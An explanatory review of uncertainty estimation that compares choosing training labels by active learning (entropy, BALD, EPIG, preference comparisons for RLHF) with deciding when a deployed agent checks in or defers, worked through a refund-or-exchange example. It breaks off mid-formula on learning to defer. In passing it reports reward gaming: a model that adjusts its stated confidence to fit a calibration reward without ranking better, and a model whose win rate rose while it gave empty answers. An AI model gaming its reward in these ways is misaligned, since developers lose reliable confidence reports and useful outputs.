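# Using one uncertainty estimate to choose training labels and to decide when an AI agent checks in

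## Asking for help in training and in deployment

A machine-learning system can ask people for help at two stages. During training, it can choose which examples a person should label, which is called active learning. After release, it can pause during a task and ask the person it works for what to do. Pausing matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by using software tools, sending messages or buying things. These agents are now mostly based on large language models. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that can answer its questions.

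One example is an agent that handles returns for online shoppers. Its developers can afford 500 human labels, each recording whether a shopper's message called for a refund or an exchange. After release, the agent reads a message from a new shopper, its principal, and may ask that shopper a question before it files anything with the shop. An obvious rule for both stages is to ask where the agent is most unsure. This requires an uncertainty score, a number that ranks inputs or states by how unsure the system is. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats the two stages as closely related, since a system abstains when its score passes a threshold and active learning is another use of the same scores. Should the same score be used for both choices?

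### The two requests compared

A label query is a request during training for a human label, comparison or demonstration. In a check-in, a deployed agent pauses to ask its principal for information, a choice or approval.

| | Label query | Check-in |
|---|---|---|
| What the system asks | The right output for a stored example | A missing fact, a preference, or permission |
| Who answers | An annotator or expert | The principal |
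| What the answer changes | The model's parameters, and so its behaviour on many later inputs | The present action |
| Who pays | The developer, from a labelling budget | The principal, in time and attention |
| Is an action pending? | No | Yes |

*Active Learning to Guide Labeling Efforts for Question Difficulty Estimation* (2024) describes the usual training loop. The system scores a pool of unlabelled examples, an expert labels the most informative ones, the developer retrains the model on the enlarged set, and the loop repeats until the model is accurate enough or the money runs out. Nothing waits on any single answer. Active learning in this form aims at a low final error rate and, as *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) points out, ignores the errors that the model makes along the way. A shopper whose jacket comes back in the wrong size cannot ignore them.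 (That paper's own setting lies in between: inputs arrive one at a time, and both wrong guesses and label queries count against the system.)

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, name two differences between asking a user and active learning. First, a follow-up question serves the current problem, whereas a label in active learning should improve the model on other inputs. Second, users, unlike a database, may not know the answer, and they lose interest if the questions keep coming. *BED-LLM* (2025), a method for choosing questions in conversation, adds a practical reason to keep the model fixed and change only how it gathers information: data about a user's preferences rarely exist before the conversation starts.

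### Where an uncertainty score comes from

Suppose a shopper writes, "The jacket doesn't fit, please sort it out." A single model gives "refund" a probability of 0.6 and "exchange" 0.4. If the agent chooses the more likely answer, its estimated probability of being wrong is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which can serve as its uncertainty score.

A developer can also train several models on the same data from different random starting points and compare them. Here are five models' probabilities of "refund" for the same message and for another one, "Please do a like-for-like on the jacket."

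| Message | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Doesn't fit" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Like-for-like" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The averages are identical, so a score based on the average is 0.4 for both, but the disagreement differs. When an answer counts only as right or wrong, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, measure disagreement as the probability each model gives its own most probable answer minus the probability it gives the group's most probable answer, averaged over the models. For "doesn't fit" the result is 0. For "like-for-like" the two dissenting models each contribute 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, which gives 0.28 when averaged over all five models. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, compare the two cases to several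 doctors who all say they cannot make a diagnosis and several doctors who make contradictory ones.

The third source is the agent's own statement. The agent might write "I am 80% sure this is a refund," which gives an uncertainty score of 0.2. That score need not match the 0.4 from the same model's probabilities, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the kinds of signal are not interchangeable. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists comparisons that reached different conclusions about which is better, and shows that the winner can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. The choice often depends on which signals are available. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues that most commercial interfaces hide the model's probabilities and that drawing many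 samples at every step costs too much, which leaves stated confidence.

A language model can spread its probability over many strings without being in doubt, because strings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" give the same answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends measuring uncertainty over meanings. It adds that this is harder for actions, since whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences in the task. Sampling one model repeatedly also can't replace training several, because the samples recover that model's own probabilities, here six refunds in ten, and would not reveal that another model trained on the same data disagrees.

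### Aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty

The two messages express different kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a person who may be equally unsure whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

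Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, put the distinction in terms of expected error. For an input x:

- Total uncertainty T(x) is the expected error of the prediction the model would make now.
- Aleatoric uncertainty A(x) is the expected error of the best possible predictor given the same x. It remains however much training data of the same kind a developer adds.
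- Epistemic uncertainty E(x) = T(x) − A(x) is the excess that comes from the model's ignorance, which more training data could remove.

Suppose 60 of every 100 shoppers who write "doesn't fit" want a refund. The agent picks refund and is wrong 40% of the time, as the best possible predictor would be, so T = 0.4, A = 0.4 and E = 0. Now suppose "like-for-like" always means an exchange but rarely appears in the training data. The five models together favour refund and are wrong every time. Here T = 1, A = 0 and E = 1, and a handful of labels would fix the error.

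The agent has no access to these true values, but it can estimate them with the formulas of Hofman and colleagues. For "like-for-like", the formulas give a total of 0.40, made up of 0.12 aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. This estimate gets the type of uncertainty roughly right but its size badly wrong. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) stress that the popular formulas are estimators and can be far off when there is little data. The formulas may also fail to separate the two types of uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities may also be correlated, for instance when a model errs mostly on ambiguous inputs, so a high correlation does not prove that the estimates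 are bad.

The split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what the system can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when a learner measures one feature and separate cleanly when it also measures a second. In an example from Heiss and colleagues, price and floor area leave it very uncertain whether a house will sell within a month, and adding the location removes much of that uncertainty. Engineers had encountered the problem earlier. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if not, so the label depends partly on the modeller's plans.

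An agent that can ask questions often faces uncertainty that the user can resolve but more training labels cannot. Ten thousand more labels for "doesn't fit" would confirm the 60/40 split and leave the error at 0.4, but the shopper can reduce it to zero by saying "a refund, please." Kirchhof and colleagues argue more generally that developers cannot train such uncertainty away, because it arises when the user leaves something out. Their example is a user asking when the first Harry Potter film came out, which depends on the country. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, are similarly ambiguous.

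In Bickford Smith and colleagues' formal account, how much of an uncertainty is reducible depends on the loss function, the learning method and the policy for gathering data. Buying labels and asking the shopper are two such policies. Buying labels can remove none of the 0.4 "doesn't fit" uncertainty, while asking the shopper can remove all of it.

Authors who skip this step produce conflicting labels. The agent instructions in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) classify a missing order number as epistemic and a choice between two colours as aleatoric, although the user can supply either. Under Paplhám and colleagues' definitions, both are aleatoric when the message omits them, because collecting more messages from other people would not reveal this shopper's order number. Advice on handling aleatoric uncertainty also varies. Lin and colleagues recommend asking for clarification,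 while *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* recommends abstaining. Either can be right, depending on whether someone is available to answer.

### Calibration and ranking

Confidence estimates are calibrated if, among all answers given with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, for which zero is a perfect score. To compute it, an evaluator sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

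Ranking is a separate property, usually measured by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5.

Consider ten returns, of which the agent gets seven right, and two forecasters that attach a confidence to each.

| Forecaster | Confidence on the 7 right | Confidence on the 3 wrong | Calibration error | AUROC |
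|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 1 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated and cannot tell a good return from a bad one. The overconfident forecaster separates them without a mistake and is wildly wrong about the risk. (Its calibration error is 0.29 if each value has its own bin and 0.28 if they share one. Lin and colleagues note that such choices can change which method comes out ahead.)

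Statisticians have known the constant forecaster for decades as the weatherman who always gives a 50% chance of rain. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) discusses this example. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, on a finite sample, always predicting the base rate can earn a lower measured calibration error than honest, informative forecasts. One remedy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome. *Calibeating* (2022) splits this score into a calibration part and a refinement part, which reflects how well the forecasts sort the cases. The constant forecaster's score of 0.21 comes entirely from refinement, while the overconfident forecaster's 0.27 comes entirely from calibration. The calibration error is easier to fix, because mapping 0.99 to 1 and 0.95 to 0 removes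 it entirely. No such mapping helps the constant forecaster. Heiss and colleagues likewise observe that standard calibration techniques cannot change the relative order of inputs.

Real training runs can also improve one of the two properties without the other. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a reward that penalised the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model had learned to shift its stated confidence among a few high values until the average roughly matched its accuracy.

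Label queries depend only on how the scores rank the messages. A developer with a budget of 500 labels sends off the 500 highest-scoring messages in the pool, so halving every score would change nothing. Check-ins usually depend on the level of the risk as well, because a shopper's message arrives alone and the agent has to weigh the chance of a wrong return against the nuisance of a question. The rule for weighing them is based on the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning an answer before acting. With the overconfident forecaster, an agent that asks below 90% confidence would never ask. A developer with enough records of past returns could find by trial that 97% is the right cut-off, and then the ranking would be enough for check-ins too.

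### Three meanings of "one signal"

Using one signal for both decisions can mean three things. In the weakest version, both decisions use one set of beliefs, such as the probabilities of the five models, from which the developer computes whatever each decision needs. In a stronger version, they use the same score, so one number ranks both candidates for labelling and moments for checking in. In the strongest version, they also use the same threshold, so the agent asks whenever the score passes, say, 0.25, in both training and deployment.

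If the shared score is total uncertainty, both messages score 0.40. The agent sensibly asks both shoppers, but the developer has no reason to label "like-for-like" rather than "doesn't fit", even though a label for "doesn't fit" would teach the model nothing. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the two scores are equal. If the shared score is epistemic uncertainty, the labels go to "like-for-like", but after release the agent files a refund for every "doesn't fit" message without asking and gets four in ten wrong. Sharing the model's beliefs instead of a single score avoids both problems. Epistemic uncertainty is then used to choose labels and total uncertainty to trigger check-ins, with both calculated from the same five probabilities.

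Good theory supports using the same beliefs for both decisions. Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the best available action. The same beliefs then give variance as the measure of uncertainty under squared-error loss and entropy under logarithmic loss, and each measure is correct for its loss. Hofman and colleagues also derive several scores from one distribution and argue that no single score is best.

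To decide whether to check in, the agent needs more than estimates about refunds and exchanges. It also has to judge whether the shopper knows the answer and would mind being asked, and a model trained only on labelled messages doesn't estimate either. Retraining also makes it harder to use one uncertainty estimate for both choosing labels and deciding when to check in, because training on each batch of labels replaces the estimates used to select that batch.

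Using the same threshold in training and deployment is much harder to justify than using the same score. In training, the labelling budget sets the threshold. With a budget of 500 labels, it is the 500th-highest score. In deployment, the threshold should depend on how much a wrong return costs and how much a question annoys the shopper. If the two thresholds are tied together, doubling the labelling budget lowers both, and shoppers get more questions even though neither of those has changed.

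## How uncertainty chooses which labels to collect

In each round of the active-learning loop, the model scores the pool of unlabelled messages, annotators label the highest-scoring batch, and the developer retrains the model on all the labels so far. Collecting 500 labels in batches of 50 takes ten rounds. With smaller batches, each choice could use more of the earlier labels, but the developer would have to wait for annotators more often. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses batches of 50 for that reason. However, a batch can be repetitive. If 50 shoppers wrote some version of "like-for-like", all 50 messages could top the ranking, although the model would learn most of what it could from the first few labels.

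### Entropy, disagreement and BALD

Uncertainty sampling, the simplest strategy, picks the inputs whose labels the model is least sure of. A common score for it is predictive entropy, the average information in the unknown label y of an input x:

H[y|x] = −Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x)

With two possible labels, entropy runs from 0 bits, when the model is certain, to 1 bit, when it gives each label a probability of 0.5. One model is enough to compute it. The five models from the previous section give "refund" an average probability of 0.6 for both the "doesn't fit" and "like-for-like" messages, so each has an entropy of 0.97 bits.

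Another option is to have the models vote and label the messages with the most divided votes. All five models vote for a refund on "doesn't fit", but they split three to two on "like-for-like". However, a vote count doesn't include how strongly each model leans. Probabilities of 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 would also produce a three-to-two split, even though the models would hardly disagree.

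BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, takes the strength of each opinion into account. Write θ for the model's parameters and treat each of the five models as one plausible guess at θ. Then

BALD(x) = H[y|x] − E_θ[H[y|x,θ]]

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. For "doesn't fit", every model's prediction has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so BALD is 0. For "like-for-like", the predictions of 0.90 have an entropy of 0.47 bits each, and those of 0.15 have 0.61 bits. The average over all the models is 0.53 bits, so BALD is 0.97 − 0.53, or 0.45 bits when calculated from unrounded values.

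This difference is the mutual information between the label and the parameters θ, which is how much learning the label is expected to reduce uncertainty about θ. Mutual information is symmetric, so learning θ would reduce uncertainty about the label by the same expected amount. A developer can therefore calculate it from uncertainty about two possible labels instead of uncertainty about millions of parameters.

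Entropy and BALD can rank the same two messages in opposite orders. If shoppers who write "doesn't fit" split evenly and all five models predict that split, the message's entropy rises to 1 bit, and ranking by entropy sends it to the annotators ahead of "like-for-like". The same will happen after retraining, because more labels won't make shoppers agree. The BALD score for "doesn't fit" is still 0 despite the noise, so ranking by BALD puts the unfamiliar "like-for-like" first.

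### Labels that improve later predictions

BALD counts information about any parameter, even one that doesn't affect the predictions that matter. Suppose the pool also contains a wholesaler's message, "Process under clause 9", of a kind that shoppers never send. If the models disagree about it as sharply as they do about "like-for-like", its BALD score is just as high.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose a score that asks how much a label would help with the inputs the model will actually face. Their expected predictive information gain (EPIG) is the average drop in entropy at a target input x*, drawn at random from those inputs:

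EPIG(x) = E[H[y*|x*] − H[y*|x*,x,y]]

The average covers the target inputs and the labels that x might receive. A related score, expected error reduction, replaces entropy with the error rate. It is the model's current expected error on the target inputs minus its expected error after learning the label of x. Computing this directly requires retraining the model once for each possible label of each candidate, so scoring 10,000 messages with two possible labels takes 20,000 retrainings.

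In a small example, we can reweight the five models by how well each predicted the new label instead of retraining. Suppose the only target message is "Swap it for the same one", and the five models give it "refund" probabilities of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.15 and 0.15.

| Candidate | Probabilities of "refund" | Entropy (bits) | BALD (bits) | EPIG (bits) | Expected error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
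| "Doesn't fit" | 0.60 from all five | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Like-for-like" | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| "Clause 9" | 0.90, 0.90, 0.15, 0.90, 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.006 | 0 |

If an annotator labels "like-for-like" as an exchange, the two models that predicted this label get more weight, and the probability of a refund on the target message falls from 0.60 to 0.26. If the annotator labels it as a refund, that probability rises to 0.83. Either way the agent becomes surer of its choice, and its expected error drops from 0.40 to 0.21. A label for "clause 9" moves the target probability only to 0.64 or 0.54. The agent would choose a refund in both cases, so the expected error stays at 0.40.

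The two prediction-oriented scores are close relatives. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that in classification, choosing the input with the highest EPIG also minimises the expected error after the label arrives, if cross-entropy measures the error. (Cross-entropy penalises a model for giving the true label a low probability.)

They also construct a case in which the BALD score grows without limit while the information gained about the predictions of interest shrinks to zero. In their experiments, BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more unusual inputs for it to select. EPIG often did better than BALD across their datasets and models, especially when much of the pool was irrelevant. They argue that discarding unusual inputs beforehand is not a general solution, because an unusual input can share features with common ones and help the model learn about them.

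EPIG needs an unlabeled sample of the inputs that the model will receive. A developer could use real shoppers' messages for this sample even if privacy rules forbade sending them to annotators. A check-in doesn't need a sample, because the agent already has the message it must act on. This is one reason label selection and abstention have different best scores, as a proof discussed later confirms.

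### From labels to comparisons

Developers of language models often collect comparisons instead of labels. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

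The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(x,a) is the score of answer a to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers a to b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Only the difference between two answers' scores affects which one is chosen. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 0.73 probability of being preferred, and so do scores of 12 and 11. The scores themselves therefore can't be determined from comparisons, and two reward models may score the same answer 2 and 12 yet agree on every comparison. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) warn that a wide spread of raw scores across several models may mean nothing for this reason, so they measure uncertainty about the pair instead.

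The formulas for entropy and BALD, and the loop itself, carry over unchanged if x stands for a prompt with two answers and y for the winner. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses this loop to build a dataset. It takes prompts in batches, estimates a lower and an upper reward for each answer, collects comparisons and retrains the reward model on everything gathered so far. The distinction between noise and ignorance still applies. A predicted probability of 0.5 may mean that people's tastes differ (noise) or that the reward model was trained on nothing like the two answers (ignorance).

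RLHF has used active selection from early on. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models and asked people to label the comparisons on which the models disagreed most. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) calls this a crude approximation to information gain and reports that Christiano's team found that it worsened results on some tasks.

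Training an ensemble also takes a lot of compute. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) offers an alternative called Preference EKF. It keeps a running estimate of a single reward model's parameters, compressed to 200 dimensions, along with the uncertainty in that estimate. After each answer, it updates both with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for inferring a hidden state from noisy measurements. The developer can then draw 100 plausible reward models from the estimate, whereas an ensemble typically has five.

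Zhou and Biyik tested Preference EKF on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a model robot walk, with 60 comparisons for each task. It predicted preferences as well as or better than four other methods and trained about five times faster than an ensemble. They also tested information gain (BALD applied to comparisons), disagreement and entropy as scores for choosing comparisons. Active selection matched or beat random selection for all five methods only when it used information gain.

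A computer generated those preferences from a known reward. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers, none of the methods fitted the data well. They attribute this to differences between annotators, which their method can't represent because it was built to learn one person's preferences.

Zhao and Jun question whether labels should aim to reduce uncertainty everywhere. A reward model must above all rank the better answer higher. Suppose it estimates the reward difference for one pair of answers at 3, give or take 2, and for another at 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is already clear. Zhao and Jun score each pair by the half-width of its interval minus the size of the estimated difference. The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.3, so they request a label for the second.

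Labeling only pairs whose intervals still contain zero can take far fewer labels than choosing pairs by interval width alone. In one constructed problem with d unrelated pairs, all but one have a reward difference of 1 and the last has a small difference ε. Choosing by width alone takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while this rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The argument assumes that no pair is exactly tied. A tied pair's interval would keep containing zero, so the rule would keep requesting labels for it after settling every other pair.

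### Comparisons with random selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and in the online version the current model writes the answers being compared. The four models trained had at most 7 billion parameters, and the prompts came from two public datasets: HH-RLHF, for helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback, for following instructions. The judges were other AI models instead of human annotators, and ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to members of OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

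The active method first picked the prompts on which the language model's answers had the highest entropy. It then picked the pairs of answers with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. The random baseline drew pairs with the same labelling budget.

Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain. The table gives some of their harmlessness results, averaged over three runs. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model to its starting point. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in accuracy on general benchmarks.

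| Model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |

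Active selection took 181 seconds for each cycle of querying and updating, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. The extra three minutes of computing are hard to justify when another AI model supplies the labels cheaply, but would matter less if each label came from a paid expert.

The clearest benefit of active selection was stability. With random selection, some runs of Gemma-2B collapsed and lost much of their general ability, which active selection prevented. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern with the DeBERTa judge. Oh and colleagues say that active selection never produced a meaningful gain in win rate, but their own figures show higher average win rates with it in all three unstable combinations. However, three runs are few, and results under random selection varied enormously between them. A high win rate can also be misleading. In one example, Gemma-2B's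 win rate rose above 70% even though it ended up returning only empty answers.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection method, and it was an unusual one. It chooses pairs with the largest reward difference, which favours pairs the model already ranks clearly. A baseline in *CoAct* (2026) instead picks the pairs whose order the model predicts with the least confidence, although both papers cite the same 2024 work by William Muldrew and colleagues. The first stage of Oh and colleagues' method, which uses entropy, also can't distinguish noise in the data from gaps in what the model has learned. The negative result is therefore strong evidence against this method but only weak evidence against scores such as BALD.

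Other recent work does report gains. Zhao and Jun trained a simple linear reward model on top of a frozen language model, using HH-RLHF data and averaging over 50 runs. The reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately when their method chose the training labels than when the labels were chosen at random or by four other strategies. It was also better at picking the best of eight answers, as scored by two larger reward models, though some of those differences were within the margin of error.

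Cercola and colleagues raised a small reward model's accuracy from 56.1% to 59.7% with 1,400 comparisons, averaged over three runs. Choosing uncertain comparisons may not explain the gain, because their method also favors strong answers, and favoring strong answers alone reached 59.3%. In a single larger run with 3,500 comparisons, favoring strong answers alone did best, at 63.5%, against 58.7% for favoring uncertain comparisons alone and 54.9% for the baseline.

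The largest reported reduction in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), where a new method matched the performance of standard RLHF with fewer than 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000. The method chose comparisons using a reward model that represents its own uncertainty. But it also changed the training signal and updated its models as comparisons came in, whereas the baseline learned from a fixed dataset. The tenfold reduction reflects all these changes combined, and the share due to choosing better comparisons is unknown.

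The evidence for active selection is strongest when a developer fits a small reward model to few comparisons and scores candidate comparisons by how much the model has yet to learn about them. Active selection might help less when fine-tuning a capable language model. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because such a model needs little adjustment and its own answers already supply varied and relevant pairs to compare.

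### Choosing labels by a model's own confidence

Uncertainty scores are least helpful when a model is confidently wrong. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, using mathematics problems, where a label is the correct answer. A language model attempted each problem several times and earned a reward for each attempt that matched the label. For problems without a label, they treated the model's most common answer as correct. They used labels for 20% of the problems and compared ways of choosing which problems to label. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of the Qwen3 model.

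| Selection rule | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Entropy of the model's answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| Average probability of its answers | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| Most misleading majority answer (needs the true labels) | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, their method | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Labels for every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

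Both rules based on the model's confidence stayed within 1.5 points of random selection. Entropy can put the wrong problem first. Suppose six of eight attempts at one problem give the same wrong answer and two are right, so training on the majority answer rewards the wrong attempts. On a second problem, three attempts share a wrong answer, two are right and the other three each give a different wrong answer. The second problem has higher entropy, 2.16 bits against 0.81, so a rule that picks the highest entropy would label it first. But the majority answer does more damage on the first problem. Wang and colleagues measure this damage as the distance between the training signals that the majority answer and the true answer produce, which is 5.7 for the first problem and 4.8 for the second.

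Choosing labels by this distance beat random selection by 2.8 points for the middle-sized model and 4.1 for the largest, but did not beat it for the smallest. The rule is impractical because measuring the distance requires labels the developer hasn't collected yet. CARE instead predicts the distance with small classifiers trained on the labels collected so far. The classifiers use the model's internal activations, the length of its answers, and how much the answers vary. CARE also discards problems whose majority answer looks unreliable, so its lead over the other rules doesn't come only from better label choice.

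### Sending uncertain judgements to a stronger judge

A developer can also use a reward model's uncertainty to decide which comparisons another model should judge, without collecting labels for later training. Xu and colleagues do this during RLHF. Their reward model handles most comparisons, and the uncertain ones go to DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that reasons before giving a verdict and costs far more to run.

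Xu and colleagues' method estimates the two types of uncertainty separately. A predicted preference close to 50/50 indicates aleatoric uncertainty, and distance from the training data indicates epistemic uncertainty. The method uses only the epistemic estimate to decide whether to send a comparison to the judge. They reason that a stronger judge can help with unfamiliar answers but can do little about a real difference in taste.

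On two benchmarks with known right answers, this worked better than sending the same number of comparisons at random.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain sent | Accuracy, random sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

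The judge alone scored 92.3% on RewardBench and 88.1% on RM-Bench. The effect on the language models trained this way was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended questions, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge. It rose to 29.8% when uncertainty-based routing sent 18% of comparisons to the judge, and to 28.5% with random routing. On MT-Bench, a conversation test, the best uncertainty-based run and the best random run both scored 7.71 out of 10.

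Although all this happens during training, the request resembles a check-in more than a label query, because the verdict is used for the current comparison and the reward model is never trained on it. Xu and colleagues note that retraining on the verdicts would complete an active-learning loop. Epistemic uncertainty is a sensible trigger here because the judge sees the same prompt and answers as the reward model and differs only in skill. It fails as a trigger for "doesn't fit" because the shopper has information that the agent lacks.

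## How a deployed system decides to hand over a decision

After release, the agent handles one message at a time and must either act on it or defer, which means handing the decision to a person or a stronger system. The basic rule for deferring dates from 1970 and uses only the agent's confidence and the penalty for deferring. The rule is optimal under assumptions that often fail for agents, and the agent must estimate something more for each assumption that is dropped.

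### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong return costs the shop $20, and passing a message to a returns clerk costs $4 of the clerk's time. With a wrong return as the unit of cost, an error costs 1, abstaining costs λ = 0.2, and a correct return costs 0. If the agent's most probable answer has probability p, acting on it costs 1 − p on average. Acting is at least as cheap as abstaining when 1 − p ≤ λ, so the agent should act when

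p ≥ 1 − λ

Chow derived this rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Here the agent acts when p is 0.8 or above. For "doesn't fit", p is 0.6, so acting has an expected loss of 0.4, twice the loss from abstaining, and the agent sends the message to the clerk. With two possible answers, p is never below 0.5, so an agent with λ above 0.5 would never abstain.

The agent only needs to know whether the probability is above or below a threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when abstaining costs 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

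Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the system abstains at each λ. Suppose that raising λ from 0.20 to 0.21 makes the agent act on another 2% of messages. The agent has about a 20% chance of making an error on each of these, so the overall error rate rises by about 0.4 percentage points. A developer can calculate this increase without labels, provided that the agent's probabilities are right.

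The rule assumes that the probabilities are correct, that all errors are equally bad, that abstaining carries a fixed penalty, and that the agent makes a single decision.

### Wrong probabilities and unequal costs

Chow's proof applies when the true probabilities are known. In practice, according to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), developers commonly estimate the probabilities from examples and use the estimates in Chow's rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule may not give the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probabilities are estimated, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, an agent that is overconfident only about refunds might need a threshold of 0.9 for refunds and 0.8 for exchanges.

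*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) notes that different error costs also call for different thresholds. Suppose that wrongly filing a refund costs 1, but wrongly filing an exchange costs only 0.5. If the shopper wants a refund with probability p, filing a refund costs 1 − p on average and filing an exchange costs 0.5p. If abstaining still costs 0.2, the agent should file a refund when p is at least 0.8, file an exchange when p is at most 0.4, and abstain in between. No threshold on the probability of the most likely answer can produce this behaviour, because that probability is 0.65 both at p = 0.35, where the agent files an exchange, and at p = 0.65, where it abstains.

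The cost of abstaining can also vary by input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x), which changes the cut-off for input x to 1 − c(x). If the clerk's time costs 0.1 on a quiet afternoon and 0.3 during a sale, the agent should hand a message with p = 0.85 to the clerk on the quiet afternoon and handle it alone during the sale.

### Comparing the agent with the expert

A clerk also makes mistakes, and more of them on some messages than on others. Learning to defer includes these mistakes in the cost of abstaining. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier h, which gives an answer, together with a rejector r, which is 1 when the system defers and 0 when it doesn't. If y is the right answer, m is the expert's answer and c is the cost of asking, the system should minimise

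E[(1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · (1{m ≠ y} + c)]

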